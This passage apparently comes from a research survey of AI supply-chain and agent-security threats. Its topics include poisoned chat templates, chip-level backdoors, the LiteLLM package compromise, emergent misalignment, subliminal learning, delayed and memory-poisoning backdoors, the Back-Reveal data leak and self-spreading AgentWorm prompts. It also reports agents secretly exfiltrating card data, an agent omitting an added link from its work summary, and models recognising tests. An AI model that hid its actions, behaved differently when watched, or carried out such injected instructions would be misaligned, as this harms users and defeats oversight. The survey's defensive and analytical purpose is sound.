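\end{cases}
$$

where $\pi$ is a hidden instruction placed at the very top of the text, above the operator's own instructions. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the text it would have received from the clean template. With it, the model receives an order in the position it has learned to obey most readily. The attacker needs no access to the weights or to the customer's machines, only an account from which to publish the altered copy.

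Fogel and colleagues tested this on eighteen models from seven families. The triggers were ordinary polite phrases that users might well type without prompting from the attacker. One hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, which cut average accuracy on simple factual questions from about 90% to 15%. Neither the phrase nor the altered template had much effect alone. Another instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. This never happened without the trigger. With the trigger, it worked in an average of 90% of trials when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when the model had to encode it.

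They also put altered models into two widely used open-source agents. A web-browsing agent sent a shopper's card details to the researchers' server as soon as a checkout form appeared, then completed the purchase normally. A programming agent added a link to an outside script to a website it was building and didn't mention the link in its summary of the work. Both attacks worked in every triggered trial, but there were only four trials of the first and five of the second.

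Larger tests gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the hidden instruction took control of Mistral-8B in 60.9% of triggered episodes and GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9%, but Qwen3-8B in only 19.2%. In most of the episodes where the attack on Qwen failed, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished, so Fogel and colleagues don't credit Qwen with better security. A defence that marks outside material as untrusted had no measurable effect, because the hidden instruction arrives as part of the trusted text. On a second benchmark, a defence that warned the model against injected instructions cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks.

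Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files, because they mainly look for files that run dangerous code on the host machine, and an altered template only writes text. This backdoor should still be far easier to find than an edited neuron, because a template is readable source code. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates on the platform, few enough for people to review and for software to compare with the developers' originals. The attacks they describe are their own demonstrations, not real-world incidents.

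### Chips

A hardware supplier can put part of a backdoor in the chip instead of the model. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues adjust up to three neurons in an image classifier to produce unusually high values when a picture contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square. The adjusted model by itself still classifies that picture correctly. On the altered chip, a small circuit monitors one or a few bits of those neurons' values. When the values cross a threshold, a second circuit changes the final scores so that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer.

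Someone who tests the model on an ordinary computer therefore finds no misbehaviour, even if they happen to use the trigger. On the altered hardware, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on three standard image collections, with a negligible loss of normal accuracy. The added circuits increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%. A circuit can also count or keep time, so an attacker could delay the backdoor until a device had been running for months.

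The attacker must control the design or manufacture of the chip, or the software that configures it. Amgain and colleagues consider custom chips for small devices and vehicles, and exclude the general-purpose graphics processors in data centres, where most large language models run. They argue that hardware tests would miss the added circuits, but did not run any. They cite documented backdoors in military-grade programmable chips, but acknowledge that nobody has seen widespread incidents involving AI accelerators.

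### Model files that run code

Some older formats for model files can contain program instructions as well as numbers. The best known, Python's pickle, rebuilds a saved object by following the instructions in the file, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's program. Anyone who can upload a model can try this, and Reese and colleagues noted that people have found such files in public repositories. Microsoft scans prominent models in its own catalogue for such malware. Newer formats that store only data remove this danger, but the software that reads them can bring it back. Fogel and colleagues mention a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models. The package rendered chat templates without isolating them, so a malicious template could run arbitrary code.

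### How attackers compromised LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Companies also run it as a central gateway that holds their access keys for several model providers. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with a different program. LiteLLM's maintainers still describe parts of the account below as their current understanding.

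On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a free scanner that developers use to check their software for security problems. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), the attackers redirected existing version labels in Trivy's repository to a malicious release. Projects that specified a version by one of these labels then got the attackers' code.

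LiteLLM's automated build system ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check without fixing which version to use. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes two further weaknesses: all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. This let the compromised scanner steal the credential for PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages.

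At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the credential to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and they uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The code in 1.82.8 also ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials, server login keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They also installed a program that checked every five minutes for further code to run, and tried to spread through clusters of connected servers.

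**11:48.** Callum McMahon of FutureSearch published a warning. He had been testing a code editor plugin that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malicious code in 1.82.8 started a new Python program, which ran the malicious code again, and this repeated until his machine ran out of memory. As with the half-second delay in XZ Utils, the attackers' mistake exposed the attack.

At 12:44, the attackers tried to hide the warning by filling the discussion with comments. Snyk counted 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds. The attackers then used a maintainer's account to close the discussion. Proulx (2026), who investigated the account takeover for Boost Security, found that the attackers also defaced 15 of the organisation's repositories and made 70 private ones public.

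PyPI then quarantined the package, but accounts differ on when. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, Snyk says about three hours, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI runs the index. The 40-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with the timeline, since PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload and took another 72 minutes to act on it.

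During that time, users downloaded the two malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI put normal traffic at about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads equalled about 46% of that figure, so PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was latest. The number of victims is unknown because automated systems may download the same package many times. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it used fixed versions of its components.

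As with XZ Utils, checking the files for tampering would not have helped, because the attackers had uploaded them to PyPI with a genuine credential.

Three days later the attackers published malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services, which stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript package index npm and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. According to PyPI, such a campaign sustains itself because malware on developers' machines collects publishing credentials, which the attackers use to put malware into more packages. The tools hit in March included two security scanners and a gateway for AI models, all of which need wide access to secrets to work.

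### The pattern in confirmed attacks

In May 2026, attackers also put malicious code into the Python client of Mistral, a French AI developer. The same month, someone published a malicious repository on Hugging Face and falsely presented it as OpenAI's. It showed 244,000 downloads, which was probably inflated. Attackers have a reason to fake popularity because users take it as a sign of safety.

Attackers can also exploit agent skills, which are sets of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for certain kinds of tasks. Researchers who examined 98,380 published skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. An attacker only has to persuade a user to install a malicious skill. The agent then treats the instructions as legitimate and may run the scripts with the user's permissions.

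| What the attacker alters | Who is in a position to do it | Known malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, memory tables or adapters | Anyone who can write to the stored file or publish a modified copy | Microsoft had seen no use of Lazarus by November 2026 |
| Chat template | Anyone who publishes a converted copy | Researchers' demonstrations |
| Custom AI chip | Chip designers, manufacturers and suppliers of configuration software | Backdoors documented in other chips, no widespread incidents with AI accelerators |
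| Model file that runs code | Anyone who can upload a model | Yes |
| Software package | Anyone with a publishing credential | Yes, including LiteLLM, Telnyx and Mistral's client |
| Agent skill | Anyone who can publish a skill | Yes, 157 confirmed |

These confirmed attacks used ordinary malicious code or plainly written instructions, mostly to steal credentials. This makes sense because malicious code in a package works whichever model the victim uses and can steal passwords within minutes, while a backdoor in the weights may go untriggered for a long time and then fail. An attacker who chose to backdoor the weights would need a reason to value stealth over speed, as the person behind "Jia Tan" evidently did.

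One kind of attack can also enable the other. Lazarus requires a compromised account, pipeline or storage system, and the LiteLLM malware collected the kind of credentials that give access to these. An intruder who stole a model developer's cloud keys in March could have used them to sell access or to replace a weights file. Only the sale of access would be likely to be noticed quickly.

### What the lack of confirmed weight backdoors is worth

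None of the confirmed attacks above planted a backdoor in a released model's weights. Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not yet appearing outside the laboratory, and Microsoft's statement about Lazarus suggests the same. Both statements are based on what particular observers had seen, not on a survey of the models in circulation, so at the end of 2026 it was still an open question whether anyone had maliciously backdoored a released model's weights.

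How much reassurance the silence offers depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed. Suppose a person initially gives probability $p$ to the existence of such a backdoor, and let $d$ be the probability that, if it existed, someone would have found and reported it by now. If there are no false reports, then after hearing of none the person should believe in it with probability

$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1 - p\,d}
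$$

Someone who starts at 50% and thinks detection is 90% likely should drop to about 9%. If they think detection is 10% likely, they should drop only to about 47%. The starting value is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that the argument depends mostly on $d$, the chance of detection.

Several results suggest that $d$ is low for a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models. Its trigger does nothing until the victim has adapted the model to a new task by prompt learning, a method that takes little compute. In one test, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time before that step, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Six published defences classified most of the poisoned models as clean, and two of the six missed every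 one. A company that scans a model when it downloads it, as most would, is therefore checking before the backdoor can be triggered.

Newer tools also have gaps. Microsoft released details of a scanner for language models in February 2026. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it works best on backdoors with a fixed output and can't examine models whose files are private. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could spot Lazarus's edits when asked to look for them, but that reliable detection required comparison with the original weights. Kirkwood pointed out that the company gave no detection or false-alarm rates with its recommendation, and that an attacker who knows about the scanner can design an attack to evade it.

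Once a backdoor has been active on many machines, its effects, such as stolen passwords, strange network connections and altered code, give investigators a place to start. LiteLLM's malware lasted less than three hours, but it was clumsy and sat in a readable file that McMahon could open once he became suspicious. If an agent with edited neurons had leaked the same passwords, investigators might well have blamed prompt injection or a bug, replaced the passwords and kept using the model.

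The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that attackers are not using weight backdoors widely. Attackers can also easily steal credentials by other means, which is a separate reason to believe this. But the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against the existence of a few backdoors that have not yet been triggered.

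## Can hidden behaviour appear that nobody planted, or only after testing?

Both happen. Training can leave a model with a conditional rule that nobody intended. A system can also pass its tests and misbehave later, because a customer has adapted the model or because the records it consults have changed.

### Shortcuts that work like triggers

A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such a shortcut a natural Trojan. Nobody plants it, but anyone who discovers it can use it as a trigger. In their aerial photography example, a classifier may come to rely on soccer fields to recognise schools, because schoolyards often have one and military bases rarely do. An army that knew this could build a soccer field on a base to get the base labelled as a school.

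The programme's testers compared natural triggers with planted ones in traffic-sign models, some backdoored and some clean. They searched each model for a small patch that would make it misread signs. Excluding cases where the search rediscovered a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. In those remaining cases, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Small patches of random noise nearly always had success rates below 10%, so an attacker would have to search for a natural trigger rather than just cover part of the sign.

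The programme also studied language models under the heading of natural Trojans, but researchers had deliberately poisoned the misbehaving models in those experiments. The team measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it processes a text. Two poisoned versions of Google's Gemma-2 each gave their own trigger word more attention than a clean version did. This helps to explain how planted triggers work but isn't evidence about natural ones, which the team left to future work.

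### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence of unplanted behaviour in language models. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code that the users had not asked for, and gave no warning. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many other areas.

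In the original tests, neither of the two control groups became misaligned. One had been trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause misalignment, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was giving it to people who hadn't asked for it.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. The fairer estimate is the 6% misalignment rate on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The rate was 20% on eight questions they selected afterwards because the answers were interesting.

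Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions completed 240 neutral sentences three times each, and a separate model scored every completion from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment was the difference between the average scores:

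$$
\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{s}_{\text{insecure}}
$$

This subtraction removes the effect of any damage that fine-tuning on code does by itself. They ran the comparison twice for each model, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.0 and 1.2 points) showed a significant difference both times. Three other models did so in only one run. Given a prompt about what it would do after a betrayal of trust, the secure version of DeepSeek described ending the friendship, while the insecure version described hunting the person down and shooting them.

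Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were more susceptible overall. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a finding that rewarding a model in training for exploiting flaws in how its work is scored can cause the effect without any harmful content.

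Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so a developer could stop training in between. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. But this may not always work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in Schreiber and Goldstein's follow-up, early stopping removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another.

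Other researchers question how stable the effect is. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it and at first seemed to show that a few good examples could cure it, but most of that cure came from a difference in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that nobody has established why narrow training affects behaviour so widely. Emergent misalignment has appeared in enough models to be a real effect, but rates from different studies are hard to compare.

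### Triggers that nobody chose

Emergent misalignment is harder to catch when it appears only on certain subjects. Dubiński and colleagues looked for it in models that had already passed the standard tests. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the researchers set the same questions at sea. For example, a remark about boredom on a fishing trip produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, while the same remark about a road trip produced none.

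The researchers had not chosen fishing trips as a trigger. Fish distinguished the bad examples from the good ones, so a rule that depended on fish fitted both, just as a rule that depended on a bright pixel fitted the poisoned digits. Here, though, the model extended the rule to subjects that never came up in the recipes.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues asked the resulting models general questions, first normally and then with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

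| Model | Insecure code in training data | Normal questions | Answer formatted as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who noticed a problem might try to repair it with further training on good examples, but after 10,000 of these, models still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise, to make the model less likely to adopt it generally. After this training, the statement itself triggered the bad behaviour, as did harmless statements of similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training production models. When Dubiński and colleagues made their training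 more like Anthropic's, they found less misalignment, though still some.

They also revisited the control in which users requested insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on that data was significantly misaligned when questions resembled the training prompts, a problem the original tests had missed. The remedies still helped, often eliminating misalignment on ordinary questions and lowering it on the others. But a developer who accidentally includes some bad examples in a large, mostly good dataset could get a model that passes the standard tests and has a trigger nobody knows about.

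An attacker could exploit this tendency to generalise. In an inductive backdoor, a model infers the trigger and the payload from training examples that need not contain either. Betley and colleagues introduced the idea in a second 2025 paper, alongside a broader effect they call weird generalisation. For instance, models fine-tuned on bird names from an earlier century sometimes took on the persona of someone from that time. A reviewer checking those bird names for harmful text would find none.

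### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait from data that have no visible connection with that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The researchers called this subliminal learning. It matters for the supply chain because developers routinely train models on text written by other models.

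Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They generated 10,000 number sequences for each student, discarded any that contained anything except numbers and separators, and tested the student with 50 different questions, 100 times each. They suspected that the effect depended on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, a cheap and common method, leaves each original table of weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains an adapter beside it:

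$$
W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA
$$

$B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. The rank $r$ is the width of these tables and limits how complex the change can be, while $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. In one setting, a preference for wolves transferred best at rank 32 and more weakly at lower and higher ranks. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, subliminal learning disappeared.

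The effect also depended on context, with an ordinary part of the standard setup working much like a trigger. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which includes the model's name, the figure rose to 50.4%, but it was 12.9% when the instruction was left out at test time. The researchers then switched the adapter on only while the model processed its own name in the instruction, which restored most of the effect for the two animals they tested this way.

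The word "artifact" in the title fits these experiments but may not apply to every model. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent transfer in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service because OpenAI doesn't publish how it works, and they saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. Subliminal learning therefore looks too unreliable to be an attacker's first choice, though a filter that only checks for suspicious content would not stop it.

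### A backdoor that waits for the customer

In BadBone, an attack on image models, an attacker plants the behaviour, but the trigger works only after prompt learning. In prompt learning, the customer leaves the downloaded weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels, which software then adds around every picture. With the right border, a model that sorts pictures into 1,000 general categories can do a new job, such as sorting satellite images by land use.

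The attacker can't know exactly which border the customer will train. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, solved this by imitating the customer. They trained a border on similar images, then held it fixed and adjusted the model's weights to respond to the trigger when the border was present. They repeated these two steps, using a combined loss for the weights:

$$
L = \gamma L_{\text{trigger}} + \beta L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha L_{\text{original}}
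$$

The terms penalise the model for failing to give the attacker's chosen answer on triggered pictures, for errors on the customer's ordinary pictures, and for errors on the model's original task. The multipliers $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ weight them. With only the first term, the attack always worked, but accuracy on the customer's ten categories fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

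With all three terms, the trigger did no better than chance before adaptation and almost always worked afterwards. It still worked more than 97% of the time when the customer trained a patch instead of a border.

The poisoned model could also look better than a clean one. In one standard test it classified 91.0% of the customer's ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 51.6% for a clean model adapted in the same way, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. But its accuracy on the original task fell from about 76% to 72%, which a careful customer might notice. The attacker needs a good idea of the customer's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces and the customer's task was recognising animals and vehicles, the adapted model was almost useless. Help Net Security adds that the attack works only if the customer matches old categories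 to new ones as the provider recommends, and that nobody has recorded it in a deployed system.

### A backdoor that counts

An attacker may prefer to wait until people trust the system. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, imagine a financial chatbot that gives sensible answers about a certain stock thousands of times and then, on a day that suits the attacker, starts urging people to buy it. Their prototype keeps a count $O$ of how often the trigger has appeared. In simplified form, the backdoor's test is

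$$
T(x, O) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the trigger is in } x \text{ and } O \ge O^{*} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $O^{*}$ is a threshold that the attacker sets, such as 10,000 appearances. Below the threshold, the trigger does nothing, so a tester who happened to use it would see an ordinary answer. On four text-classification benchmarks, the prototype kept its accuracy above 94%, and its attack success rate after activation was about 99%.

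Ding and colleagues argue that the delay lets attackers use everyday words as triggers, because their early appearances cause no visible harm. This is plausible, but their main experiments used rare words.

A model with fixed weights keeps no record of earlier requests. To delay the hidden behaviour, the attacker had to add a separate module that stores a count of requests, for example while packaging the model for distribution. Defenders can look for this module because it is an extra part of the model's structure. A customer who loads only the weights into a trusted copy of the original design should avoid it.

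A backdoor can respond to the date without a counter if the harness puts the date in the model's prompt. Nief and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model wrote insecure code only when its prompt stated a particular year. The model's weights were the same whichever year the prompt stated.

### One record in an agent's memory

An agent's memory can supply the state that fixed weights lack. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes it with two operations:

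$$
M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)
$$

$M_t$ is the content of the memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, including what the agent read and did. The operation $U$ writes to memory at the end of a session. At the start of a session, the operation $\rho$ uses the user's request $x_t$ to search the memory left by earlier sessions and returns the context $c_t$ for the model. Neither operation changes the model's weights.

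Suppose the fictional coding agent reads the documentation of an outside software library while fixing a bug. An attacker has added what looks like a note from an earlier job, about a release that succeeded after someone turned off a security check. The agent fixes the bug correctly. At the end of the session, the memory software saves the note as a useful experience. The library's owners notice the edit the next day and reverse it, but the agent still has a copy of the note.

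Five weeks later, a programmer asks the agent to prepare a release. The memory software converts the request and each stored record into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. A common way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$
\operatorname{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}
$$

The value is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The false note is about preparing a release, so it scores highly and enters the agent's context as advice from past success. The agent turns off the check even though the programmer's request was harmless, the library's documentation is clean again, and the model file is identical to the one the company tested.

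*MemoryGraft* (2025) uses this method, which relies on an agent's tendency to imitate what seems to have worked before. The attacker needs no special trigger phrase, because any sufficiently similar job retrieves the record.

*AgentPoison* (2024) gives the attacker more control over when the attack takes effect. Its software searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a small, separate region of the embedding space, where retrieval reliably finds the poisoned records. Requests without the phrase should still retrieve ordinary records. The attack doesn't train the model, and it outperformed four other methods in tests on three agents.

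Poisoned memory can also reinforce itself. *MemoryDojo* considers an attacker who changes only a tool's output, not the memory software, the user's requests or later tool results. But if the false note influences the release in week five, the record of that release also goes into memory. Deleting the original note may then leave a second record, in the agent's own words, of a release that succeeded with the check turned off.

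### What "adaptive" can mean

Test results can also be misleading even when nothing in the system changes. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is only weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't keep learning from the people it talks to. Its behaviour can still change within a conversation, because each answer depends on the text before it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmful medical or security examples in the prompt produced broad misalignment at rates of 2% to 17%, without any training. Insecure code in the prompt produced none. Once the harness clears the conversation text, the weights retain nothing from it.

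Changes that last beyond a conversation have to be stored somewhere, such as in the agent's memory, in the documents it searches or in the harness, where an update can add a tool or alter an instruction. A provider may also replace the weights with a new version, sometimes one trained on records of earlier use. In that case the model has learned from its users, but through a separate round of training that someone chose to run.

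This is a practical reason to define a backdoor over the whole system, as Matsuoka does. If the coding agent turns off a security check in June, a company may be unable to reproduce the fault even after confirming that its model file matches the one it approved in January. Its engineers would also need the memory, harness settings and retrieved documents from that day.

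## What can a compromised agent do in a connected network?

A compromised agent can leak what it can read, damage what it can change and pass instructions to any agent that reads what it writes. How much harm it does depends on the harness. Matsuoka notes that the same hidden rule may produce only a suspicious sentence in a chat window, but can destroy data if the harness gives the model a shell, cloud credentials and shared storage.

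### How agents connect

An agent acts through tool calls. The harness lists the tools in the model's input and describes each in plain language. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request, such as a web search with its search terms, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next step, and a long job may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

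The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as access to a calendar or a database, to any agent whose harness follows the standard. The server also supplies the tools' descriptions, so whoever runs it writes part of what the model reads.

Agents can also message each other, through ordinary email and chat or through a channel for handing off parts of a job. Agents that share a memory can influence each other without sending messages. For instance, the false note about skipping a security check would reach every agent that searched the shared memory.

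OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, combines all of these. Zhang, Wei and colleagues report in *AgentWorm* (2026) that it had more than 40,000 active installations and worked with over 50 messaging platforms. Everything an OpenClaw agent receives, from any sender, goes into a single stretch of text, and all of it affects what the model writes next. The model therefore cannot reliably tell its owner's orders from a stranger's.

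### Five conditions for a leak

An agent can leak a secret to an outsider only if five conditions hold at once. Matsuoka writes them as

$$
\text{leak} = S \land T \land A \land E \land R
$$

where $\land$ means "and". The table applies the five conditions to the fictional coding agent that sent out a database password.

| Condition | In the coding agent | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| $S$: access to a secret | The agent can read the password | A separate service logs in to the database on the agent's behalf |
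| $T$: activation | The build fails with the chosen error message | The company finds and removes the backdoor |
| $A$: authority to act | The harness carries out any web request the model proposes | A person must approve requests to new addresses |
| $E$: a way out | The company's network lets the request through | The network allows only listed addresses |
| $R$: a receiver | The attacker's server records the password | The hosting company shuts the server down |

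The leak needs all four conditions, so it fails if any one of them is false. If the network blocks the request, the password stays inside the company even if the error message appears and the model proposes the leak. The company usually doesn't know the trigger, so it can't be sure of removing $T$, but it does control $S$, $A$ and $E$. As Matsuoka notes, a model on a machine with no network connection can't send anything to its maker, whatever its weights contain.

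But the company has to remove the condition completely. Blocking unknown websites does not remove $E$ if the agent can still send email, and Matsuoka lists several less obvious routes, including search queries and web addresses that a program opens automatically. The five conditions apply only to leaks, because an agent can delete files without a way to send data out or anyone to receive it.

### Back-Reveal

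In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an attack called Back-Reveal that meets all five conditions using tools many agents already have. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant. A user downloads it and connects it to web search and to a memory of earlier conversations. When a question contains certain ordinary terms from the user's field, the model retrieves stored information about the user and sends it to the attacker's server, disguised as a search request. It also answers the question, so the user sees nothing unusual.

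Zhang and Pei tested three models with between 7 and 20 billion weights. They prepared versions for livestreamers, people caring for Alzheimer's patients and students of AI. Each trigger combined one to five terms, with 2,500 training examples per combination. The models looked up the memory and then contacted the attacker's server in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered trials. On 5,000 general questions, triggers of two or more terms activated the backdoor at most 0.3% of the time. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. The researchers used only synthetic user data and ran the tools in a closed test environment.

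The attacker's server can also reply. The agent receives its reply as a search result, which can lead it to ask the user for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimated how much of a ten-item profile an attacker could collect this way over several turns. Their formula for the number of items leaked after $n$ turns is

$$
\text{items leaked} \approx \min\!\left(2 \sum_{t=1}^{n} (c \cdot a \cdot d)^{t},\; 10\right)
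$$

where $a$ is the chance that the backdoor activates, $d$ is the chance that the server's reply gets past the agent's filters, and $c$ is the chance that the user keeps cooperating. They report about 7.8 items after five turns if the user always cooperates, 2.6 if $c$ is 0.5 and 0.8 if $c$ is 0.25. These figures are rough. With their measured values of $a$ (0.97) and $d$ (0.81 to 0.89), the formula gives only 5.2 to 6.5 items even when $c$ is 1. Nobody measured the leak in conversations with real people, and Zhang and Pei themselves describe the highest estimate as an upper bound.

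Zhang and Pei also tested two widely used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Neither prevented the leak, because both inspected the text that came back from searches, while the stolen data left in the outgoing request. Zhang and Pei recommend restricting the agent to approved addresses, which would remove $E$, and separating the tool that reads memory from the one that sends requests, but they didn't test either measure.

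### Worms made of text

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The Morris worm of 1988 used software flaws and weak passwords to spread across the early internet within hours. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Morris-II, a later research demonstration named after that worm, which spreads through email assistants that search old messages for relevant information. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant, including one to copy the whole text into outgoing mail. When an assistant retrieves that email, it leaks data and forwards the instructions, and the recipient's assistant can then do the same.

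The Morris worm exploited flaws that programmers could patch. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that no patch can remove the weakness behind a worm like Morris-II, because an agent must follow instructions to be useful. This is a good argument about the model, but defenders can also change the software around it.

Morris-II ran on simplified email assistants, and it stopped spreading once an assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentWorm to last longer and tested it on unmodified OpenClaw. In a shared chat, an infected agent persuades another agent to add steps to its own startup file. OpenClaw loads this file at the beginning of every session and gives it the same authority as the owner's instructions. The added steps make the agent run the attacker's payload and pass the same steps on to other agents.

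The infected agent could deliver the steps by sharing a web page, recommending a malicious skill or posting the text directly. Zhang and colleagues paired each method with three payloads, which collected details about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched further orders from the attacker. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the steps entered the startup file, the payload ran after a restart and the agent passed the worm on.

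The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Malicious skills worked 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and repeated attempts raised the success rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% after one attempt to 78% after three.

No infected agent repaired itself. In 90 further trials, the added steps were still in the startup file after five restarts. The researchers also let the worm spread along chains of up to five agents. The average chain was 4.8 agents long with malicious skills and 4.1 with web pages, but only 3.0 with direct messages. Skills and web pages carry an exact copy of the steps, but each agent that passes on a direct message has to rewrite it, and small changes weakened the message. For example, a coordinator's order became a suggestion from a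 colleague.

### Warnings and isolation

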